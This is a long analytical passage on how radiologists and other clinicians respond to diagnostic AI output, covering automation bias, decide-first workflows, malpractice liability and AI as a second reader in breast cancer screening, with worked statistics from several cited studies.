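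Experience seems to protect people from false alarms better than from misses. The experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study still lost nearly half of the cancers that the AI had missed. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser that draws the same contrast. A likely reason is that experts can examine and reject a spot the AI has wrongly flagged, but have nothing specific to check when it misses one.

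Language models' output can also sway professionals. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees chose the right management for 84.0% of breast cases when the model's risk estimate was right and 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong.

Training does not remove the problem. In a trial Sánchez describes, 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy, but those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The problem is not limited to AI either. In another experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors believed it came from a human expert. Second readers in breast screening may even be more sceptical of software. *Human–AI interaction in a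 cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that they overturned wrong AI opinions more readily than wrong human ones, though they also dismissed a few correct AI flags.

### Ignoring correct advice

Professionals also reject AI output that is right. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists judged each video with and without AI. The researchers reported 1,034 pairs of decisions:

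| Decision without AI → with AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong → right (helpful switch) | 86 | 5 |
| Right → wrong (harmful switch) | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong → wrong | 154 | 79 |

After seeing the AI's output, the endoscopists changed 91 wrong decisions to correct ones and 31 correct decisions to wrong ones, which raised their correct decisions from 710 to 770. They would have done much better by copying the AI, which was right 880 times. They switched from a correct decision to the AI's wrong one only 20 times, but their final decision was wrong despite correct AI output 165 times, or in 16% of all decisions.

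They were also not very good at telling good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer 36% of the time (86 of 240) when it was right and their own first answer was wrong, and 29% of the time (20 of 70) when it was wrong and their first answer was right. In interviews, many could say only that the AI "did not feel right", which would be a poor explanation in court.

Sixteen of the switches were away from the AI's answer, either from right to wrong when the AI was right or from wrong to right when the AI was wrong. Some of these switches were probably ordinary inconsistency, which a second session without the AI would measure.

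The GPT-4 trial with 50 doctors may be another example. According to Sánchez, the doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. They may have ignored good advice, though they may also have asked the model the wrong questions. Some experts hardly respond to AI at all. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, experienced radiographers said they would change their minds in only two instances, or 1.1%. Such experts are safe from switching to a wrong answer because of AI, but they get almost no benefit from it.

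### Why agreement rates prove nothing

Managers can easily count how often their staff agree with the AI, and it is tempting to treat the result as a measure of independence. Suppose two departments each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and every switch is toward the AI's answer:

| Per 1,000 cases | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 880 | 760 |
| Staff correct without AI | 850 | 850 |
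| Staff first disagree with AI | 150 | 150 |
| Helpful switches | 80 | 20 |
| Harmful switches | 20 | 80 |
| **Net effect of switches** | **+60** | **−60** |
| Staff correct with AI | 910 | 790 |
| Final agreement with AI | 95% | 95% |

Both departments override the AI in 50 of 1,000 cases, but on balance the AI prevents 60 errors in Department A and causes 60 in Department B. The agreement rate doesn't show this difference. Sánchez adds that a very low override rate may mean that staff are approving everything, but it may also mean that the AI is accurate, the cases are easy or the workflow leaves no chance to disagree.

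To fill in such a table, a department needs the first decision, the AI output, the final decision and the patient's actual condition. Routine systems often don't record the first decision, and the patient's actual condition may not be known for years. On the same scale of 1,000 cases, the endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study made about 88 helpful switches and 30 harmful ones, a net gain of 58.

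A net figure can still mislead because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. On the 28 cases the AI got wrong, Taib and colleagues' typical reader found four or five fewer cancers and cleared two or three more healthy women. Few patients would consider even a one-for-one trade fair. A screening service should therefore calculate the net figure separately for people with and without cancer.

AI advice can also go from helping staff to harming their decisions even if they respond to it in the same way. In the Barrett's study, doctors switched to the AI's answer in 36% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 29% of cases where the reverse was true. Suppose the AI alone is right in 50 of 1,000 cases and the doctor alone is right in ten. At those rates, leaving out switches against the AI, doctors will make about 18 helpful switches and three harmful ones. If a software update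 swaps those two numbers of cases, they will make about four helpful switches and 14 harmful ones. This is a good argument for Clauser's advice, which Hall quotes, that each hospital should regularly test its AI on cases representative of its own patients.

### How far the results carry over to real work

Two-thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' test had cancer. The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe puts the figure at about 0.4% in North American screening (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). He points out that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, so readers may search less thoroughly in real screening than in a test.

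The AI was also wrong far more often than it would be in use. It erred in 28 of 60 cases in the study by Taib and colleagues, 12 of 40 in the one by Dratsch and colleagues, and half of the scans in the one by Kim and colleagues. It's hard to say which way this distorts the results. Readers who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious than usual, but the tests contain an unusual number of difficult cases, on which people are easier to sway. False alarms are a partial exception, since they are common in practice when a disease is rare. If 2% of people scanned have an aneurysm and the software has the accuracy that Kim and colleagues take from earlier research, about nine flags in ten will be false.

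These tests can roughly estimate how people respond to an AI error, but the total harm also depends on how often the AI makes one. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of them have cancer, and the AI misses six of those cancers. At Taib and colleagues' rates, readers would find about four of the six without the AI and two with it. Those two missed cancers matter, but the AI may help readers find more than two others. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two people. The 6.4 figure already accounts for any cancers that readers overlooked because the AI missed them.

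The studies are also small. With 14 missed cancers, each one changes a reader's score by seven percentage points, so a single test of this size is too imprecise to justify disciplining anyone. No patient was at risk, so no reader could be sued, and readers probably dismiss AI flags more freely in these experiments than they would at work. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI flag for legal reasons even when they doubted it.

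British breast screening could get much better data on over-reliance fairly cheaply. All its readers already have to take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that sends them 60 test cases twice a year. According to *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023), 409 readers completed one optional set. If the organisers showed a random half of the readers AI output that was sometimes wrong, they could measure over-reliance across hundreds of people.

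### Test results in a negligence claim

Suppose a hospital shows its radiologists the AI output first, and both the AI and a radiologist miss a cancer. The patient's lawyer could use Taib and colleagues' figures to argue that seeing the AI output caused the radiologist's miss. Readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, so the lawyer could say the radiologist would probably have found this one without the AI. The hospital would answer that 71% is a median across 14 unusual cancers and that this tumour may have been one that hardly anyone sees. Either side could strengthen its case by having a panel of readers examine the film without the AI output or the patient's history.

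The patient would still have to prove breach, and the hospital's own test data may help the radiologist but hurt the hospital. If the tests show that most of the hospital's competent readers miss such cancers when the AI misses them, the radiologist can argue that a careful reader could easily have made the same mistake. But the same results suggest that the hospital chose a workflow in which careful readers miss cancers. An NHS trust would be liable whether the fault lay with the radiologist or the workflow, so it gains little by shifting the blame from one to the other.

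Good results would help the hospital more directly. A table of its own staff's helpful and harmful switches is unusually concrete evidence that someone weighed the risks and benefits, as *Bolitho* requires. Without that table, the hospital will have no good reply if the patient's lawyer cites a 98% agreement rate as evidence of rubber-stamping.

A hospital is in the worst position if it has run a test, found a serious problem and changed nothing. Refusing to test is not much safer, because researchers have been publishing these findings since at least 2023 and the hospital would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. In English litigation a hospital generally has to disclose documents that damage its case, and routine quality checks are unlikely to be privileged, since privilege covers documents made mainly for litigation. Many American states protect hospital peer review from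 disclosure, but whether that covers a reader test depends on the state's statute and on who ran the test. A hospital should therefore write down, before testing, what result would make it change the workflow.

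## Having the professional decide before seeing the AI output

Reader tests measure how radiologists respond to AI output on a few dozen archived cases. If a hospital also has radiologists read cases in daily work before seeing the AI output, it collects the same kind of evidence on its own patients, and each patient gets one opinion that the AI has not influenced. Pesapane advises trainees to form a reading before they open the AI output, and calls this "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer". It probably takes little effort, but how much it protects against anchoring is less clear, and the best-known recent experiment, which he led, does not settle the question.

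### The procedure

In a radiology department, the procedure could work like this:

1. The software hides the AI output and everything derived from it, including colored flags, the order of the worklist and any draft text for the report.
2. The radiologist reads the images and enters a decision, such as "recall" or "no recall", with the location of anything suspicious and a confidence level from 1 to 5.
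3. The system locks the entry and time-stamps it. The radiologist can add to it later but cannot alter it.
4. The AI output appears, and the system logs it along with the software version.
5. The radiologist looks at the images again and enters a final decision. If it differs from the locked one, the radiologist adds a line explaining why.

Recording confidence helps to interpret the changes. A radiologist who changes her mind after seeing the AI output has probably used it as intended if she was unsure at first, but may have deferred to it if she was certain. Confidence can also shift while the decision stays the same. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

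The form should have no default answers, because a default that gets locked in is poor evidence that the professional made a decision. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists rated the likelihood of 33 possible findings on each X-ray, using sliders that started at 0%. About three-quarters of the ratings stayed at 0%, and the researchers could not tell whether the radiologists had ruled those findings out or had left the sliders alone.

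If the AI is a chatbot, the professional should also keep their initial assessment out of the conversation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes how a model that has seen the clinician's assessment may give better or worse advice because of it. If the chatbot then agrees with the clinician, its agreement adds very little evidence that the assessment is right.

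### How much to record, and when to reveal

A department can require a first read on every case or on a random sample, which is enough for measurement. If the department handles 10,000 cases a year and the AI is wrong in 5% of them, a random tenth will contain about 50 AI errors, nearly twice as many as Taib and colleagues used in their test. But the procedure does not protect the other 9,000 patients, and if one of them sues, there will be no locked first read to examine. The software should select each sampled case only when the radiologist opens it, so that the radiologist cannot prepare for it.

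The department must also decide how much the radiologist writes before the AI output appears. A full report takes longest, and the radiologist may be reluctant to reopen it once it is finished. A single field takes seconds but covers only one question. If the radiologist records "no pneumonia" and the AI then marks a rib fracture, there is no record of the radiologist's independent view on the fracture. A short form with the main decision, location and confidence is probably a sensible compromise for most departments.

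Some software shows its output only when it differs from the professional's judgment in one direction. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a German system that showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious spot, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Radiologists saw alerts in 2,233 of 260,739 screenings and accepted 1,077 of them. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 204 had breast cancer. Such an alert gives a radiologist no reason to drop a cancer she has already marked, but it also doesn't help her recognize her own false alarms.

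### How a first read stops being independent

The German software also tagged more than half of all screenings as "normal" in the worklist. Radiologists could see the tag before they opened the images, so their first reads were not fully unaided. Among screenings tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (about 1.3 per 10,000) where at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer, and 25 in 107,164 (about 2.3 per 10,000) in the comparison group, where neither reader used it.

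This might mean that the tags made radiologists less careful, but the evidence is weak. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose for each screening whether to use the AI, so the women in the two groups may have differed. In both groups, radiologists also sent about 5% of the tagged screenings to a consensus meeting, which suggests that they did not accept the tags automatically. A department that wants an unaided read should still hide such tags.

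Hiding an AI flag can be dangerous in an emergency. Software that looks for brain bleeds is useful partly because it moves urgent scans up the queue. A department could let the software reorder the queue but hide the suspected finding until the radiologist has locked in a first read, although many radiologists will guess why a scan moved up.

Some professionals will make only a token first judgment. A radiologist who knows that AI output is coming may click "normal" after a few seconds and do the real reading afterward, especially near the end of a long list. Comparing the accuracy of first reads with that of the same people's unaided reads in a reader test is a better check than timing them. Real reads can also be fast, as in the German study, where radiologists took a median of only 16 seconds over screenings tagged normal and 30 seconds over those with no tag or alert. If managers use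 first reads in appraisals, staff may also record vague or cautious answers to protect themselves.

Even an honest first read does not protect against error when the professional and the AI make the same mistake. *AI and XAI second opinion* calls this "false confirmation" and describes such errors as exceedingly difficult to detect. A radiologist in this situation seems to have two independent opinions that agree, and nothing in the procedure prompts another look.

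### What Pesapane and colleagues found

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested both orders of reading in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, May 2026). Six breast radiologists at one center in Milan read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart. They worked without AI in the first session and with AI in the second. In the third, they had AI plus a heatmap of the image areas that influenced its output.

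The researchers shifted the AI's suggested BI-RADS category by one step in 30% of cases without telling the radiologists. A shift from category 3 to 4 usually turns a short-term follow-up into a biopsy, while a shift between 4 and 5 may matter very little, since both usually lead to a biopsy.

The six radiologists each read the 60 altered cases in each AI session, for a total of 360 readings per session. They saw the AI output before deciding in half of these readings and after an initial read in the other half.

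| | Followed wrong output shown before deciding | Gave up a correct first read after seeing wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| AI without heatmap | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| AI with heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The gap in the top row is only four readings, but the study is too small to show that order makes no difference. If every reading were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 percentage points in favor of AI-first reading to about 12 points against it. Because only six people did all the reading, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

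The two rates also measure different things. As AuntMinnieEurope describes them, the AI-first rate counts readings in which the radiologist followed the wrong output, including any in which the radiologist would have chosen the same wrong category without AI. The other rate counts only changes from a correct first impression to the wrong output, but its denominator seems to include every altered case, even those the radiologist had first read wrong.

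If the radiologists' first reads on these cases were as accurate as their unaided reads on the unaltered cases (86%), about 155 first reads would have been correct. The harmful switch rate would then be 61 of 155, or 39%. A fairer comparison would count how often the final answer matched the wrong AI output in each order, and this could eliminate or even reverse the apparent advantage of reading first.

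Heatmaps look more promising, though the study's design may exaggerate their benefit. The radiologists used them only in the last session, after seeing each mammogram twice. The researchers altered the AI's category but presumably not its heatmap, so an alarming category could appear beside a heatmap that showed nothing alarming. When real software makes a mistake, the heatmap usually comes from the same faulty analysis. The adjusted odds ratios also imply a smaller effect than the raw counts, with both error rates falling to about 24%. Pesapane warns trainees that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

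The least experienced radiologists followed the wrong output in 41.7% of AI-first readings, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced, though each group had only two members. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that a safer workflow may require a documented unaided read. The proposal is reasonable, but their results do not show that it reduces errors.

### What happened when veterinary radiologists decided first

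The timing of the AI output had a clearer effect on the veterinary radiologists. Fogliato and colleagues showed 11 of them the output as soon as each image opened, while the other eight had to decide before seeing it. Both groups read the same 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the output immediately reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first.

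The flag appeared once the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold are almost equally likely to be real, so a sudden jump there in how often radiologists report them is probably due to the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI output first and 11 among those who decided first. But for findings that needed urgent care, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with a flag (67% and 65%).

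Deciding first seemed to help when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. On the findings with the most reliable answers, the two groups scored as follows:

| | AI-first group correct | Decide-first group correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, a first read improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. Across all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate (91% and 90%), and the AI alone did better than either group (94%).

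The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. They also seemed less inclined to consult a colleague. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the AI-first group. Some of this may be justified confidence, but it also looks like reluctance to reopen a finished case.

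In Milan, by contrast, the breast radiologists gave up at least a third of their correct first reads when the AI was wrong. Changing a rating by one step on a scale may be easier than deciding that a finding is present after all. The veterinary radiologists also had 33 answers to reconsider on each image. A hospital therefore can't assume that the procedure will have the same effect on its own staff.

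### Cognitive forcing and language models

Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for designs that push people to think before accepting advice. A designer can ask for a decision first, provide AI output only on request, or make it load slowly. The earlier experiments that Fogliato and colleagues review mostly involved laypeople and had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first. Green and Chen found only marginal gains in accuracy, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato and two others found no effect from asking for the decision first. These designs can also take extra time and make people less willing to work with the AI.

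Trials with language models have also not settled whether professionals should decide before seeing the AI output. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement was automatically better than the AI alone.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians answered cases alone, then revised their answers after seeing AI recommendations. Their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, with very few harmful changes. In one case, a physician rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before confirmatory tests. The gain partly reflects what the study measured, because a model can freely list every recommended test while a busy doctor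 spreads tests over several visits. The results are encouraging for a decide-first workflow, but they don't establish whether showing physicians the AI output first would have worked as well.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared diagnosing before seeing the AI output with using the AI while reasoning. However, five junior specialists did the first and residents did the second, so differences between the results may come from the people rather than the order. Even after committing to a correct diagnosis, the specialists sometimes switched to the AI's wrong one.

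### What 1,000 first reads would cost

Suppose a department reads 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 50 of them, and having radiologists read each case before seeing the AI output adds 30 seconds per case. If the two rates from Milan were comparable, radiologists would make about 17 AI-related errors this way, compared with about 18 if they saw the AI output first. The department would spend about eight hours and 20 minutes more on reading to prevent about one error, and the confidence interval runs from about six errors prevented to four added.

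The 30 seconds is an assumption. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they decided before or after seeing the AI output, but their speeds varied so widely that the study could have missed a 30-second difference. In the German screening study, another 30 seconds would have doubled the median time for an untagged mammogram. It would add only 5% to the time for a CT scan that takes ten minutes to read.

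Ignoring correct AI output could be a bigger drawback of deciding first than the extra time. If the accuracy figures for veterinary radiologists applied to 1,000 yes-or-no findings, deciding first would prevent two errors among the 50 wrong AI outputs and add 19 among the 950 correct ones. A two-point difference between two small groups of vets is too little evidence to plan a service around. But a department that counts only harmful switches will not notice if deciding first also prevents helpful ones.

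### Would a jury give credit for a first read?

The most direct legal evidence comes from an American mock-jury experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 282 people read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. Doctors ordered a brain CT to rule out bleeding before giving a clot-dissolving drug. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

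In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag, and reached the same conclusion each time. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Among those given the single-read version, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) of those given the double-read version.

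The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percentage points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single read, but the increase calculated from the counts is 41%.

According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), more than half of the participants still found against the radiologist in the double-read scenario, which was close to the result for scenarios with no AI. This suggests that the double read removed the added blame for contradicting a correct AI, but not the ordinary blame for missing a bleed.

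The experiment cannot show whether jurors were rewarding independence or thoroughness, because the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's flag also read it again afterward. The preprint's conclusion leaves both explanations open, and Penn State notes that the study did not explore the reasons for the effect. A follow-up experiment could have the radiologist read the scan twice with the flag visible both times. If jurors were just as lenient, a second reading might give the same legal benefit without hiding the flag during the first.

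Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices face a likely trade-off, because reading twice takes longer but "will decrease legal liability" when a radiologist misses something. That claim is too confident for an experiment based on one written scenario. The experiment did not test a case in which the AI also missed the problem, and participants did not deliberate or hear experts. The result is still relevant to American settlements, because lawyers negotiate them with a possible jury in mind. It matters much less in England, where a judge normally decides negligence claims without a jury.

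### When the professional abandons a correct first read

The mock jurors judged a radiologist who had been wrong from the start. A locked first read can be much more damaging to a radiologist in court if it was right and the radiologist then changed it to a wrong one.

Suppose a radiologist records a suspicious mass in a woman's left breast at 10:02, with a recommendation to recall her and a confidence of 4 out of 5. The AI rates the mammogram as low risk. At 10:03 the radiologist changes the decision to "no recall" and gives no reason. Two years later, the woman has advanced cancer at that spot.

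The locked entry prevents the defense from arguing that the radiologist overlooked the mass, just as the AI's flag did in the chest X-ray example. The defense must instead explain why the radiologist's decision changed within one minute, and the AI's disagreement is a weak explanation if the tool often misses cancers of that kind. The entry also helps the patient prove causation, because she would have been recalled under the radiologist's original decision.

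If the radiologist had recorded a reason for changing the decision, such as that the mass looked the same on mammograms from six years earlier, the change would look like a considered judgment. Departments should therefore ask for a reason when someone changes a recorded view to agree with the AI, as well as when they override it. The reason matters most when the decision changes from "suspicious" to "clear", because the patient may then get no further tests.

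Deleting first reads once the radiologist has signed the final report would remove the best evidence for radiologists who looked carefully and had good grounds for their decisions. If a hospital deleted an entry after learning of a possible claim, the missing record could do more harm in court than the entry itself.

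## Using AI as a separate second reader in breast screening

With an unaided first read, the same radiologist judges a case before and after seeing the AI output, and the second judgment may be little more than a hurried revision of the first. Breast screening services in much of Europe already have two people read each case. If software replaces one of them, the remaining radiologist can decide without seeing the AI output, and someone else can handle any disagreement.

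### Double reading and the places AI can take

In double reading, two trained readers each assess a woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If neither would recall her, she gets the all-clear. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, and some services also arbitrate every case that either reader wants to recall. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) report in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* that double reading finds 6–15% more cancers than single reading. Double reading takes a great deal of expert time, since fewer than 1% of the women have cancer.

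The two human readers are often not fully independent. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five NHS screening services, and at four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Seeing that decision can anchor the second reader's judgment, just as seeing AI output can. AI that receives only the images can't be anchored this way, so replacing the second human reader with it can make the two reads more independent.

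AI can enter this process at several points:

| Place for the AI | What happens | Does the human read blind to the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the second reader | One person and the AI each read the case, and disagreements go to arbitration | Yes, if the service hides the AI output until the person has decided |
| Third reader | Two people read as before, and the AI can send extra cases to arbitration | Yes, until arbitration |
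| Safety check | The AI looks for cancers among cases the readers have cleared | Yes, for the original decision |
| Sorting | The AI's score decides whether one or two people read the case | Usually not |
| Marking | The AI marks suspicious areas for the reader | No |

When AI sorts cases, a radiologist who knows she is the only reader also knows that the AI rated the case low, even if the software hides its score. When AI replaces the second reader, the service has to deliberately hide the AI's output, because it is in the system long before the radiologist opens the images. In Kelly and colleagues' live trial run, the AI typically finished about 18 minutes after the woman's appointment, while the first human read came about two days later.

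### What independence is worth

Suppose two readers each catch 75% of cancers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, of the cancers, and together they flag 93.75%. Real misses overlap, because a faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for everybody. If q is each reader's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share of cancers that both miss = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

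At a correlation of 0.3, both readers miss 0.0625 + 0.05625, or about 11.9%, of cancers, so the pair flags about 88%. The second reader adds 18.75 percentage points when the correlation is zero, and this gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation. It is 30% smaller at 0.3 and disappears at 1, when both readers miss exactly the same cancers.

Showing readers the AI's output is likely to make their errors more correlated with the AI's. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they could see its output.

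### A third reader in Germany

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried this in routine work at a German screening unit with six sites. For each of 15,356 women, two of the unit's ten radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI output. A commercial tool, Transpara, scored every case from 1 to 10. Cases that scored 10 or that either radiologist found suspicious went to a consensus meeting, where participants could see the AI output.

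The three readers together found 115 cancers. Lehnen and colleagues then calculated what smaller teams would have found:

| | Cancers found | Cases for consensus | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| AI alone | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | 110–111 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

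As a third reader, the AI found ten more cancers and led to 149 more recalls, or about one cancer for every 15 extra recalls. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have led to five or six more cancers being found and only 15 more recalls, though a gain that small could be due to chance. It would also have changed which cancers the unit found. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI caught were of a slow-growing type, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to show that replacing a radiologist would increase the number of dangerous tumours missed, but the possibility should be checked.

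The table also allows a rough check of whether readers miss cancers independently. If they did, two average radiologists would both miss about six of the 115 cancers. The actual number was ten, which implies a correlation of about 0.18. The correlation between one radiologist's misses and the AI's is below 0.1, so the AI appears to be a more independent second reader than another radiologist.

However, the count of 115 leaves out every cancer that all three readers missed. Lehnen and colleagues cite earlier figures suggesting that German double reading finds about 70% of cancers, and at that rate about 30 more women in the group would have had cancer. Adding 30 shared misses raises both correlations to about 0.5 and removes the AI's apparent advantage. Some of those 30 tumours would have been invisible to any reader at the time of screening, so the true correlations probably lie between the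 original values and 0.5. A vendor who quotes a low correlation should have to say how it counted the cancers that all the readers missed.

The blinding may also have become less effective, because the radiologists saw the AI output at every consensus meeting and could have learned over several months what the software tends to flag. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced later reads.

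### From a flag to a recall

A flag helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and Sharma and colleagues' earlier, much larger study shows how many flags can go unheeded. They used 275,900 past screening cases from seven sites in Britain and Hungary to simulate replacing the second reader with Mia, a tool made by Kheiron, which employed several of the researchers. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, the simulation used the historical arbitration decision, or the original second reader's opinion if there had been no arbitration.

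Sensitivity on the British cases fell from 86.1% to 83.9%, within the 10% margin the researchers had set in advance, and the recall rate stayed at 3.8%. In Hungary, the recall rate fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. Arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of all cases because, at the British sites, the AI flagged many more healthy women than the first reader did. Total human workload still fell by 44.8% if arbitrating a case takes no longer than reading one, or by 30.0% if it takes four times as long.

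The AI also flagged 111 of 373 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a normal result. Only 27 of the 111 led to a recall in the simulation. Most of the others were missed because of how the simulation was designed. Both human readers had cleared these women, so there was no arbitration decision to use, and the simulation used the second reader's decision instead. A live arbitrator who saw the AI's flag might have looked again.

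Kelly and colleagues' simulation, which used Google's software, gave a more favorable result. Replacing the second reader raised detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls and cut reading time by 32%. The two studies also counted cancers differently, since Kelly and colleagues included those found only at the next screening round. Neither simulation can show how arbitrators would respond in practice, which researchers at Imperial College London and Google have studied separately.

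AI can also flag the right woman but mark the wrong place. When Google's software correctly flagged a future interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time and the exact spot 58% of the time. An arbitrator may reasonably dismiss a mark on healthy tissue. In the German study, one woman's mammogram got the top score because of a finding in her right breast, but the cancer was in her left. Lehnen and colleagues counted that as a miss.

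### Seventeen workflows in Aberdeen

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI evaluation, which used the AI system Mia with 10,889 women screened by NHS Grampian. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports that the team tested 17 ways of fitting AI into double reading. AI could raise detection by 10.4%, reduce workload by more than 30% and cut the time to notify affected women from 14 days to three. Using the AI twice, once in place of a human reader and again as a safety check, gave the best balance and did not increase recalls.

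The safety check is a sensible answer to the problem in Sharma and colleagues' simulation, because it gives someone a reason to reopen a case that the readers have cleared. But double reading would normally find about 90 or 100 cancers in a group of this size, so 10.4% more means about ten women, which is too few to rank 17 workflows with much confidence. The team also relied on simulation to compare the workflows, and some of its members worked for the software's maker.

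Replacing a human reader with AI is more cost-effective than adding AI to the existing two readers. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, modelled the NHS programme and measured health in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. Replacing one reader saved £31.07 per woman invited and slightly improved health. Keeping both readers and adding AI improved health a little more but cost an extra £72.79. Choosing the second arrangement over the first would cost about £2.6 million per quality-adjusted life year gained, compared with the £20,000 threshold they used. The most cost-effective option in the model had no human readers, so a department that wants to keep a human opinion will need to justify it on grounds other than cost.

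### MASAI and the case for showing the AI output

The strongest trial evidence is for a design in which radiologists see the AI output while they read. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on Sweden's MASAI trial of this design, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that the AI scored 1–9, and two read those it scored 10.

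The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was no higher with AI-supported reading (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit, an 18% increase, was just within the 20% that the researchers had been prepared to tolerate. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity (the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups.

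Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider adopting the method. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also treats the trial as confirmation that AI-supported reading has a role in the future of screening. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble).

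The fall in interval cancers may be due to chance. Sánchez notes that in the first of the trial's three analyses, covering 80,033 women, the difference in detection also fell just short of statistical significance. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer women fall ill afterward. At the detection rates given earlier, 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, sensitivity would have risen from 74% to 78%, about two-thirds of the actual gain, even if the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 per 1,000 in both groups.

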